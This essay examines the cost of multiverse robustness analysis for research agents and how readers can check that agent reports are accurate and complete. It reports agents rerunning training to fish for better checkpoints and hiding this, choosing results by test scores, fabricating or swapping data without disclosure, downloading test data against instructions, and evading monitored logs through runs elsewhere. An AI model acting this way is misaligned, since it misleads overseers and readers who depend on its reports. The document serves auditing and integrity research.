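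The median grid had only 192 specifications because the rating agent varied just six choices. Four choices with two options, one with three and one with four would give that number:

2⁴ × 3 × 4 = 192

The other 20 choices stayed fixed, and the rating agent fixed 83% of such choices at the authors' own option. Every specification in the grid therefore resembles the original analysis in most respects, which probably makes claims look more robust than they are. Among reproduced claims, the share supported fell as specifications moved further from the authors' own:

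| Choices changed | Average share supported |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three or more | 47% |

The first figure is below 100% mainly because the grid often used a different significance test from the paper. Changing the other 20 choices might lower the share further, though perhaps not by much, because the rating agent had already picked the choices it expected to matter most.

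Random sampling can cover more choices with little computation. A random sample of 1,000 specifications would estimate the share that support the claim to within about 3 percentage points, whether the full set contained billions or trillions. But the script would have to handle all 26 choices in any combination, and someone would have to work out which combinations make sense. A multiverse can be complete only for a stated list of choices, so analysts need to report how many choices they found, how many they varied and which option they used for each of the rest.

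### Agents and human replication teams

The ten assessments cost $553 in model fees, or about 32 cents per specification. The table compares a typical assessment with a typical run in the finance study.

| | Ten papers with data and code | Finance papers, mostly with rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per paper | 8 | About 88, most of which only ran checks |
| Agent working time | 3.2 hours | 7 hours |
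| Model fees | $56 (range $28 to $96) | Roughly $50 to $100 |

The last figure is an estimate from a sample of ten runs. The median run used 126 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), of which 1.3 million were output. The agents did most of their work with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's list prices for that model are $20 per million output tokens, $4 per million input tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens that the model has recently processed. The output would cost about $26. The input would cost about $25 if the model had recently processed all of it, and about $72 if a tenth of it was new.

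People take much longer than agents. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* cites work by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, whose replication teams spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code. At eight hours a day, that is 104 hours per article, more than 30 times the 3.2 hours agents needed for the ten papers.

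The comparison somewhat favors the agents because their hours exclude the time people spent building the pipeline, reviewing the record of each claim and stepping in when a run failed. In the finance study, the researchers left notes in the logs of 99 runs. The two groups also did different jobs, since human teams choose their own checks and don't normally estimate hundreds of specifications. But even if a person spent a full day supervising each paper, the agents would save more than 90% of the human time.

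### Where the cost lies now

Data access is the largest obstacle for outsiders. The finance study began with 620 candidate papers and dropped 228 because the data were restricted, collected by hand or missing from the researchers' own holdings. Cheaper models wouldn't have made any of these papers usable. The agents also relied on subscription databases, whose fees aren't included in the cost of a run.

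The next step is reconstruction, and its difficulty is hard to predict. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Benjamin Kohler and colleagues found that some papers are inherently harder for agents to reproduce, and that agents reproduced economics papers less accurately than political science papers.

Judging validity can cost more than the computing. If an expert spent one minute on each of the 215 options in the median finance paper, the review would take about three and a half hours. At $50 an hour, that would be roughly $180, three times the typical model fee for one of the ten papers. Many options are also too hard to judge in a minute. For example, the three AI models that judged the choice of significance test in paper H disagreed about it.

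Finally, somebody has to read the output, because a single percentage can hide how much the result depends on one choice. In one finance paper on a state law, 61% of the specifications supported the claim. The grid contained three modern methods for analysing laws that take effect at different times. All the specifications supported the claim with one method, 81% with another, and only 2% with the third. The 61% is the average of the three, and whether to believe the paper depends on which method suits its data. A single choice decided the result in a similar way in 16% of the directional claims.

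A research agent reporting on its own analysis avoids the first two costs because it already has the data and working code. It could produce its multiverse for less than an outside auditor could, but a person would still have to judge the options and read the results.

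## What if every specification means training a model?

When every specification means training a model, researchers can usually run only a small part of the multiverse. They can train a sample of the specifications, predict the rest statistically or study smaller models, but they can miss unfavourable results in whatever they don't run. Testing existing models under many settings takes far less compute than training new ones.

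### Why machine-learning forks cost so much

Agents can run a couple of hundred regressions for less than $100 because regressions reuse existing data. In machine learning, researchers create the data by training models. Whether a new method seems to work can depend on the model's architecture, the mix of training data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training), how thoroughly the team tuned the settings, the random seed and the benchmark. Changing any of these except the benchmark usually requires another training run.

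Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, proposed that researchers report results for all reasonable hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They noted that reported gains often come from better hyperparameters and not from the advertised method.

Suppose a team varies the architecture, data mix, optimiser, learning rate, batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). With three options at each fork and five seeds, the grid needs

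3⁶ × 5 = 3,645 runs

If each run takes 8 GPU-hours at $2 each, the total cost is about $58,000. Also training a baseline in every specification would double that.

The same grid would be too expensive with larger models. OpenRSI, a project that sets model-development tasks for AI agents, lists 18,432 GPU-hours for one run of a task with models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. That figure may cover several training runs, but if every point in the grid needed as much, the grid would cost about $134 million.

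### What one agent project costs

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents had never seen. At $2 per GPU-hour, each agent's allowance would cost $6,000 and pay for 375 of the eight-hour runs above. The full grid would take nearly ten times as much computing as the project.

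GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training until random variation produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

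Rerunning the same specification and reporting only the best result is an effective way to inflate a score. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Readers would need a record of every rerun to detect this. A grid of results across architectures and data mixes wouldn't be enough, because any result in it could be the best of ten attempts.

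Other agent projects had similar budgets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR capped its agents at five days and $10,000 each.

### How much the random seed matters

The seed normally sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. It often makes little difference in pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found training largely stable with some exceptions.

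*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each of three kinds of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Changing either one alone therefore produced most of the variation seen when both changed.

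Seeds can matter much more in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) across five seeds on one language task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question benchmark, so the usual error bar, which covers only sampling error, would have missed most of the uncertainty.

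Many teams still run each configuration once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran most configurations once because its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It ran three seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions, which also had the largest gain at that size. In that configuration, one secondary improvement appeared with two seeds but reversed with the third.

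A team can get a rough idea of the noise without repeating a whole run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of training, with three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one benchmark differed by 1.7 points. All three versions shared the first 90% of training, so the check can't measure variation that arises earlier.

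Another saving comes from using the same seeds for both methods in a comparison. If each method's scores have variance σ² and their correlation on shared seeds is *r*,

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.9, a team needs a tenth as many seeds for the same precision. Some agents worked this out for themselves when Prime Intellect had them train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They noticed that repeating a run with the same seed changed the result slightly, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable, but much less than changing the seed did.

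Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs on fixed seeds beat the target by a set margin. Agents in earlier experiments had passed the statistical test by abusing the number of samples. But Prime Intellect's ranking of models involved some selection. For most models, it started at least three agent runs and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart at that stage, while second and third place in the final ranking were only 10 steps apart. Prime Intellect disclosed all this, but a reader who saw only the ranking would not know how much of the order could be due to luck.

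### Random samples of the grid

A random sample can show how often a claim holds across the grid. If a share *p* of specifications supports the claim, the standard error from *n* draws is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is largest when *p* is one half, so with 100 draws it is at most 5 percentage points. Those draws would cost $1,600 in the example, or $3,200 with a baseline for each one.

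The sample can easily miss a small region of the grid. If a method fails in 1% of the grid, 100 random draws will miss every failure 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting that risk to 5% takes about 300 draws. An agent could also draw several samples and report only the best. If the true share is 50%, the best of five samples of 100 will average about 56%. The agent should therefore commit to one sample before training any models.

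In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) prefer a preregistered "mini-multiverse" of the most important choices. One of their case studies measured personality traits in German politicians' language with 960 specifications, 288 of which used fine-tuned models. Those 288 needed only 48 combinations of training settings, because the other choices were about which sentences to classify and how to test the results.

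Linde and colleagues also argue for reporting failed runs. One fine-tuned model failed completely in 36 cases. Another language model left more than half of the text unclassified, and the missing classifications were spread unevenly across political parties. Omitting such failures without disclosing them can bias the remaining results.

### Fractional designs

A fractional design runs a balanced subset of the grid. In the example, 27 of the 729 combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of every option, provided the forks don't interact. Running them with five seeds each would cost $2,160.

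The condition about interactions matters. Take an invented case with two batch sizes, two learning rates and two data mixes. A half-size design might include these four combinations:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Data mix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | B | 80 |
| Small | High | A | 70 |
| Large | Low | A | 70 |
| Large | High | B | 80 |

Mix B looks 10 points better, but the same scores would appear if the data mix made no difference and the model did well when the learning rate suited the batch size. Running the four missing combinations would show which explanation is right. An agent that already knew how learning rate and batch size interact could choose a design that made its own data mix appear responsible for the gain.

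### Predicting the runs nobody made

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, used a surrogate model, which predicts the results of specifications that nobody has run. Theirs was a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and it attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a range for each setting and train models at points spread across the whole space.
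2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Train more models at the points expected to reduce the total uncertainty most.
4. Repeat until there is enough evidence to decide whether the settings interact.

This search explores the whole space, including settings where a method does badly, whereas an ordinary hyperparameter search concentrates on the settings that look best.

Their first case study compared two optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, on an image-recognition task. Earlier researchers had disagreed about which was better, and some had found that SGD's advantage disappeared when they tuned a usually ignored Adam setting called epsilon. Bell and colleagues varied epsilon and the learning rate across 96 combinations. SGD performed better across a wide middle range of learning rates and Adam performed better at the extremes, though the predictions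 were less certain at the high end. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation and epsilon almost none.

In the second case study, Bell and colleagues tested whether training with large batches makes models worse at handling new examples. They used three architectures, three image collections, and a range of batch sizes and learning rates. On two of the collections, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, so they found no consistent evidence that large batches hurt performance on new examples. On the third, none of the models learned to classify new images.

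This second conclusion is less secure than the first. Of 224 training runs, 9 failed to converge and 115 missed the required training accuracy, which left 100 for the analysis. The formal evidence that batch size and learning rate interact was also weak, at less than 2 to 1, although the plotted results showed the pattern clearly.

The whole project took 1,138 GPU-hours and cost about $775. Bell and colleagues trained only one model per point, so seed noise could distort individual results. A surrogate can also miss a narrow region of failure between two sampled points. The choice of range leaves the most room for selective reporting, because a study restricted to the middle learning rates would have found SGD better almost everywhere.

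### Early stopping and small models

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes successive halving and Hyperband, two methods that stop poor configurations early and give the freed compute to promising ones. Suppose 81 configurations each get 1/81 of the full training. The procedure keeps the best third, triples their training and repeats until one configuration has trained fully. Each of the five rounds uses as much compute as one full run, so the search uses the compute of about five full runs instead of 81.

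This is a good way to find a strong configuration, but it doesn't describe the whole grid well. The survivors were kept because they scored well, so we can infer little about the rest from the share of survivors that supports a claim. Some configurations also start slowly and finish well. For example, Prime Intellect's best recipes included schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, which can look worse until the rate falls. Prime Intellect also found that weaker agents abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed. A report should therefore give the stopping rule and the last score of every stopped run.

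Running the full grid is practical when the models are small. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. The best entries take seconds, so 3,645 runs would take a few hours.

However, the better method at a small scale may not be better at a large one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led with small batches, while GRPO caught up and often overtook it as batches grew. PPO's extra network was worth the added computing when computing was scarce, but when it was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO while using less of it. An author who favours either method could report only the scale at which it does better without saying anything false. Results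 at several scales would at least show whether the advantage grows or shrinks.

### Reporting the tuning budget

A new method can also beat a baseline because its inventors tuned it more. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and each one's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across hyperparameter settings. If the new method gets 50 tuning trials and the baseline gets 5, the new method's best score will be about 1.1 points higher on average.

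*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score after *n* tuning trials, as a curve over *n*. The curves for different methods can cross, so the best method may depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning went into published results. In one case the estimate was about 18 GPU-days, which the original paper had not reported.

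*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original estimator is biased, usually downwards. Suppose three trials score 70, 72 and 80. The original method estimates the expected best score of two trials by drawing with replacement, so it sometimes draws the same trial twice, and it gives 76.2. The unbiased estimate is 77.3, the average of the best scores (72, 80 and 80) from the three possible pairs of different trials.

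More recent work reduces the number of trials needed. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) fits a formula to 48 trials and extends the curve beyond them, whereas the confidence bands of an older method became uninformative after 8. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) offers a fixed list of five settings that was at least three times as efficient as a broad random search on most tasks. A shared list would let a team tune its baselines the same way as its own method, using little compute.

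A tuning curve covers only the trials that its author counts, which may leave out informal experiments run before the official search. The search range may also suit the new method better than the baseline.

### Re-evaluating saved models

A researcher can test a trained model again without retraining it. In the example, three benchmarks would triple the number of results to 10,935 without adding training runs.

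*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 saved models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, using four GPUs. The settings varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt, and whether the score came from the model's written answer or from the probability it gave each option. One model scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setting. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setting, but two of them did so under only one setting each, with leads of one question and three questions.

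Parupudi considers all 26 settings defensible, but a score of 31% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some settings may not suit that model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case. A model scored 21% because the prompt format was incompatible with the scoring method, so the score did not measure what the model knew. An evaluation grid needs the same validity checks as any other multiverse.

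The effect can also be modest. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle often switched ranks, but the top and bottom groups remained separate.

Randomness in the answers adds further variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on maths tests. One test had only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer added more than 3 points. An agent could try every seed and setting and report only the best score, but reporting all the scores would require no extra runs.

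### What a proportionate report would contain

A report on a machine-learning experiment could reasonably include:

- the forks that the agent found, varied and held fixed, as in any multiverse
- every training run it started, with the settings, seed, computing time and last score, including reruns, failures and runs it stopped early
- the main comparison on at least five seeds, with the same seeds for the new method and the baseline
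- a random sample of the training grid, fixed before any results, with a standard error
- the tuning budget and search range for each method, including informal trials
- results for the saved models under every valid evaluation setting
- results at two or more scales if the claim extends to larger models

An agent with 3,000 GPU-hours could reserve a fifth of them, enough for 75 eight-hour runs. Ten runs would test the new method and the baseline on five seeds each. Another 64 would compare the two in 32 randomly chosen specifications, which would estimate the share of specifications where the new method wins with a standard error of at most 8.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a method that wins in almost all specifications from one that wins in half, but not one that wins in 60% from one that wins in 70%.

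A developer who can afford only one training run of a very large model could still provide the log, the re-evaluations and the results from smaller models. The report should then state that the claim about the large model is based on a single run.

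## How can a reader check that the reported multiverse is the one that was run?

A reader can check whether a reported multiverse is accurate by rerunning a random sample of its results. Checking that nothing is missing is much harder because it requires a record of everything the agent ran, and such a record covers only the accounts and machines that somebody monitors.

### Accuracy and completeness

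A report is accurate if each result comes from the analysis it is attributed to, and complete if it includes every analysis the agent ran.

Suppose the agent in the invented tutoring study runs all 32 specifications and then changes the lowest estimate from −0.65 to 0.65. Its report is complete but inaccurate. Now suppose it runs the same 32 specifications on maths, reading and science scores and reports only the maths results. This report is accurate but omits two-thirds of the estimates.

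A reader can spot some omissions by counting results. The tutoring grid should give 32, so if the report has only 30, two are missing. But counting only checks the grid that the agent declared, so it would not reveal the reading and science grids.

### A test of two earlier AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that neither system could have seen the answers in training.

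They began with the choice of benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 data sets, which had random names and appeared in random order. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 runs and took the first four on the list in 82% of them, so its choices were careless but not biased towards easy data. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy data when it could identify them from earlier scores. The easiest of five difficulty groups made up 47% of its choices when the prompt listed the best previous score on each data set, and 18% when the prompt gave no earlier scores.

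The next experiment tested whether the systems trained on the test data. Luo and his colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 7 of 40 runs, a system replaced the full data with a subset or with synthetic data of its own, and three of those runs scored 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution.

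The systems could also choose between two equally valid performance measures, one of which the experimenters had made look worse. Neither consistently reported the better-looking one. Their choices often depended on which measure the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used a different measure altogether.

The last experiment exposed selection on test results. Researchers are supposed to choose between models using training and validation data, and to use the test data only for a final score. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment got the worst score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

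| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the highest test score about half the time, even though that experiment was the worst on everything else. A score chosen this way is too high on average, for the same reason that the lowest of several p-values is too low. A reader who reran the chosen experiment could still get exactly the reported score.

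### What auditors find with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit projects for each of the four problems: poor benchmark choice, training on test data, misuse of measures and selection on test results. Half of the projects had the problem being checked. With only the paper, the auditor classified 51% correctly, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it classified 74% correctly, and the share of selection cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

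It also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, nearly four in five of its flags would be false alarms. The experimenters created some of the faulty projects by changing the code and editing the logs to match. A dishonest author could edit a log just as easily to hide a fault.

Newer auditors do much better when the records are well organised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every action, query and version of the code. They took 50 claims from its report on a star-classification project and altered 25 to inflate the results. With the saved records, an auditor built on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the auditor finds every altered claim and flags no others. With the report alone, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have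 missed most of the alterations when it had only the report.

The same auditor did worse on the less organised records of two other systems. In one test, the experimenters deleted a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

A searchable record also helps people. Four reviewers with the paper, the code and an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors in an hour, while four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The groups were tiny, but the difference is plausible because manual checks take so long. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), reviewers spent hours working through code and logs to understand one odd result from the original AI Scientist.

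### Do newer agents report more accurately?

Most of the evidence suggests inaccurate reporting is still common. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 research runs from six combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3. Their automated auditor found at least one integrity violation in 299 of the runs, and an average of 13 per run. On a separate set of 60 runs, 87% of the auditor's findings matched those of human experts, and it found 83% of the violations the experts had marked.

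Some of the violations behind the figure of 299 are minor, such as a citation with the wrong year, but 58% of the findings were misdescriptions of work the agent had done or overstatements of what it showed. In one run, an agent tested how often its selection procedure chose each of three models across 40 resamples of the data, and the counts were 38, 25 and 22. The agent then added a fourth model without repeating the test, and reported that its chosen core had appeared in more than 90% of resamples.

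In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models tasks that the models could not complete honestly. When data were missing, all seven made up data instead of stopping, and some did not disclose this. Taking the pressure to finish out of the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often.

A system's design also affects how often its claims match their evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, 2026) built a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims did not match their evidence, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three comparison systems had higher mismatch rates in every case.

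### Rerunning the code

The most direct test of a report's accuracy is to run the submitted code and compare the results with those reported. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, did this for 12 usable papers from each of five AI research systems. The reported score matched the rerun in all 12 papers from their own system, but in only five of the 12 from The AI Scientist v2.

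In four of that system's seven failures, the model writing the paper had seen scores from several experiments and reported one that came from code other than the submitted code. One paper gave a score of 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. Another of the four reported a score that was too low, so the model did not always pick a better number.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the report is wrong. Another system also matched in only five papers, but its mismatches came from missing helper files, a modified scoring program and random variation.

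A report can be inaccurate even when rerunning its code reproduces its numbers. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 code repositories made by research agents. They had to set 92 aside, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. Of the other 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of those the code had problems such as using a different method from the one described. A program can even print the same stored number on every run without calculating anything. A checker therefore has to read the code as well as run it. Reading it can also reveal decisions that the report never mentions.

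### How well agents reproduce published results

AI agents can do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 93% | 62% |
| Papers with every result correct | 78% | 36% |
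| Tasks where the agent could not produce an answer | 0% | 18% |

These rates measure how well agents run working code, not how much of social science is reproducible. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because of missing materials. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, so current agents probably do better.

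Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised 63% and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Anyone who uses an agent to check a multiverse should therefore hide the reported results from it until it has finished.

Many of Codex's failures came from missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. An author can prevent most of these problems by supplying a container with the data, code and software already set up. The checker may then not need an agent to run the code.

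### How many results to rerun

A checker doesn't have to rerun everything. If a share *f* of the reported results is false and the checker reruns *k* of them at random, the probability of catching at least one false result is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

With 5% false results and 60 reruns, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of results that are false | 20 reruns | 60 reruns | 300 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
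| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result, the checker needs about 3/*f* reruns, where *f* is the fraction of results that are false. Small grids need slightly fewer, because the checker never draws the same result twice. In a grid of 192 results, ten of them false, 60 reruns would catch at least one 98% of the time.

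The author must submit all the results before the checker draws the sample. Otherwise, the author could falsify only those that nobody will rerun. The checker should also always rerun the headline result, since a random sample of 60 from a grid of 192 would miss it more than two-thirds of the time.

The formula assumes that every rerun gives a clear answer. If a checking agent confirms 93% of accurate results, 60 reruns will produce about four mismatches even when every reported result is accurate. Someone has to investigate each mismatch before accusing the author.

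A checker can rerun 60 regressions in almost no time, but rerunning 60 of the eight-hour training runs in the earlier example would cost $960. Training results also vary from run to run, so the checker has to allow some difference between the reported and rerun results. Meng and colleagues allowed 1% or three standard deviations of the scoring noise, whichever was larger. If a checker allowed three standard deviations for variation between training runs, an author who reported the best of ten identically configured runs would usually pass, because the best of ten is typically only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

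### Why reruns cannot reveal missing analyses

A checker can rerun only the analyses in the report. If the tutoring agent's grid omits the option to drop extreme scores, the 16 remaining results will still all reproduce.

To find missing analyses, the reader needs evidence of what the agent ran. The simplest evidence is a run log, but an agent that writes its own log can leave runs out. Several methods make such omissions harder.

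**Append-only logs.** The author can make later changes visible with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry in the log gets a hash *h* calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Deleting the seventh entry would change the hash of every entry after it. The author could still rebuild the whole log, so someone outside the project has to receive the latest hash at regular intervals. Readers can then detect changes to any entry made before the last hash was sent, but they can't detect an analysis that the agent never logged.

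**Commitments.** An author can also share the hash of an analysis plan and publish the plan later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the plan has not changed. The author should add a random string to the plan before hashing it, because readers could otherwise guess a short plan by hashing the likely options. Like preregistration, a commitment offers little protection if the author may already have analysed the data. An author could also commit to 20 plans and reveal only the one that worked, unless a public register shows all 20.

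The company or university that runs the agent can record every command from outside the agent's workspace, where the agent can't edit the record. Queen and colleagues' system is a close example because it saves every action automatically. Its record showed that an agent had downloaded test data against instructions, and in which round. The researchers went back to an earlier saved version and reran the later rounds with stricter controls. Readers have to trust that company or university, which may itself want the favourable result.

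A checker can compare the computing time billed with the time used by the logged runs. If a project paid for 3,000 GPU-hours and the log accounts for 2,400, the other 600 could have been used for 75 unreported eight-hour training runs. This check doesn't work for ordinary regressions, because thousands of them can run in a few unexplained minutes. The agent's token use is a little more informative, since choosing an analysis takes far more computing than running it, but one short script can still run an entire grid of analyses.

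**Hardware attestation** relies on chips that can sign a statement that a particular program ran on them, using a secret key that the machine's owner can't read. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as one of several alternatives to cryptographic proofs. It is fast, but readers must trust the manufacturer and the software in the chip's protected area. A signature shows that a program ran, but it doesn't rule out other runs on the same chip or a different one.

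### Proofs of training

When each specification is a trained model, rerunning the multiverse takes a lot of compute, and the developer may want to keep the data and model private. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that a training run took place as described.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to check a training run. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a checker repeats short stretches of training to see whether each saved version leads to the next. The check takes little compute, but according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to produce false proofs that also take little compute.

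Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed methods for showing which data produced a model in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. These methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. In one method, the trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which would also make it harder to try several seeds and keep the best.

A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee. It lets a checker verify that a computation was correct without seeing the private data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to a data set and a model, proves that training on the data set produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions about both.

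The main obstacle is cost. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a common kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving an eight-hour run would take 8,000 GPU-hours and cost $16,000.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. For the main operations in a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

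Neither kind of proof establishes completeness. A developer could train ten models, prove everything about the best one and never mention the other nine.

### Runs on another account or machine

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random reruns | The code produces the reported results | Any analysis not in the report |
| Append-only log | Nobody changed or deleted an entry after sending out its hash | Runs that never entered the log |
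| Commitment | The plan existed by a certain date | Earlier analyses and unrevealed plans |
| Platform logging | What ran on that platform | Runs on other platforms |
| Compute accounting | How much computing on that account is unexplained | Small runs and other accounts |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | Anything else that ran, there or elsewhere |
| Proof of training | A particular training run produced the model | Other training runs |
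| Proof of a model's score | The committed model achieves that score | How many models the developer trained |

All of these methods can show that a run took place, but they can't show that the record includes every run. A researcher could try 20 prompts on a personal laptop, pick one that gives a good result, and run it once on a monitored platform. The platform's record would be accurate and tamper-proof but would omit the 20 trials on the laptop.

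It may be easier to make hidden runs useless than to detect them. The school district in the tutoring study could withhold data on a random half of its pupils until the agent has committed to a grid and a summary. The agent could run any number of analyses on the first half, on any machine, but it could not choose analyses to fit chance patterns in data it had not seen. The drawback is that halving the sample makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large. A data owner could instead allow analysis of the full data only on a monitored platform, which works as long as nobody copies the data out. Neither approach is possible with data that anyone can already download and analyse in private, such as the surveys in the immigration study.

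## Which selective reporting would a complete and accurate multiverse still miss?

Even if an agent runs every specification in the grid and reports every result accurately, someone can still select the data, the project, the prompt, the conclusion or the literature that the report cites. An error shared by every specification can also go unnoticed because the results agree.

| What the grid leaves open | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
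|---|---|---|---|
| Study design and data | Collecting data until the result is significant | Fix the design in advance, or repeat the study with other designs | More participants |
| Which project to publish | Publishing one success out of 20 attempts | A register of all projects | Enforcement, and a stricter threshold |
| The prompt | Changing the question after seeing the results | A record of every session, or a test on new data | Less flexibility or precision |
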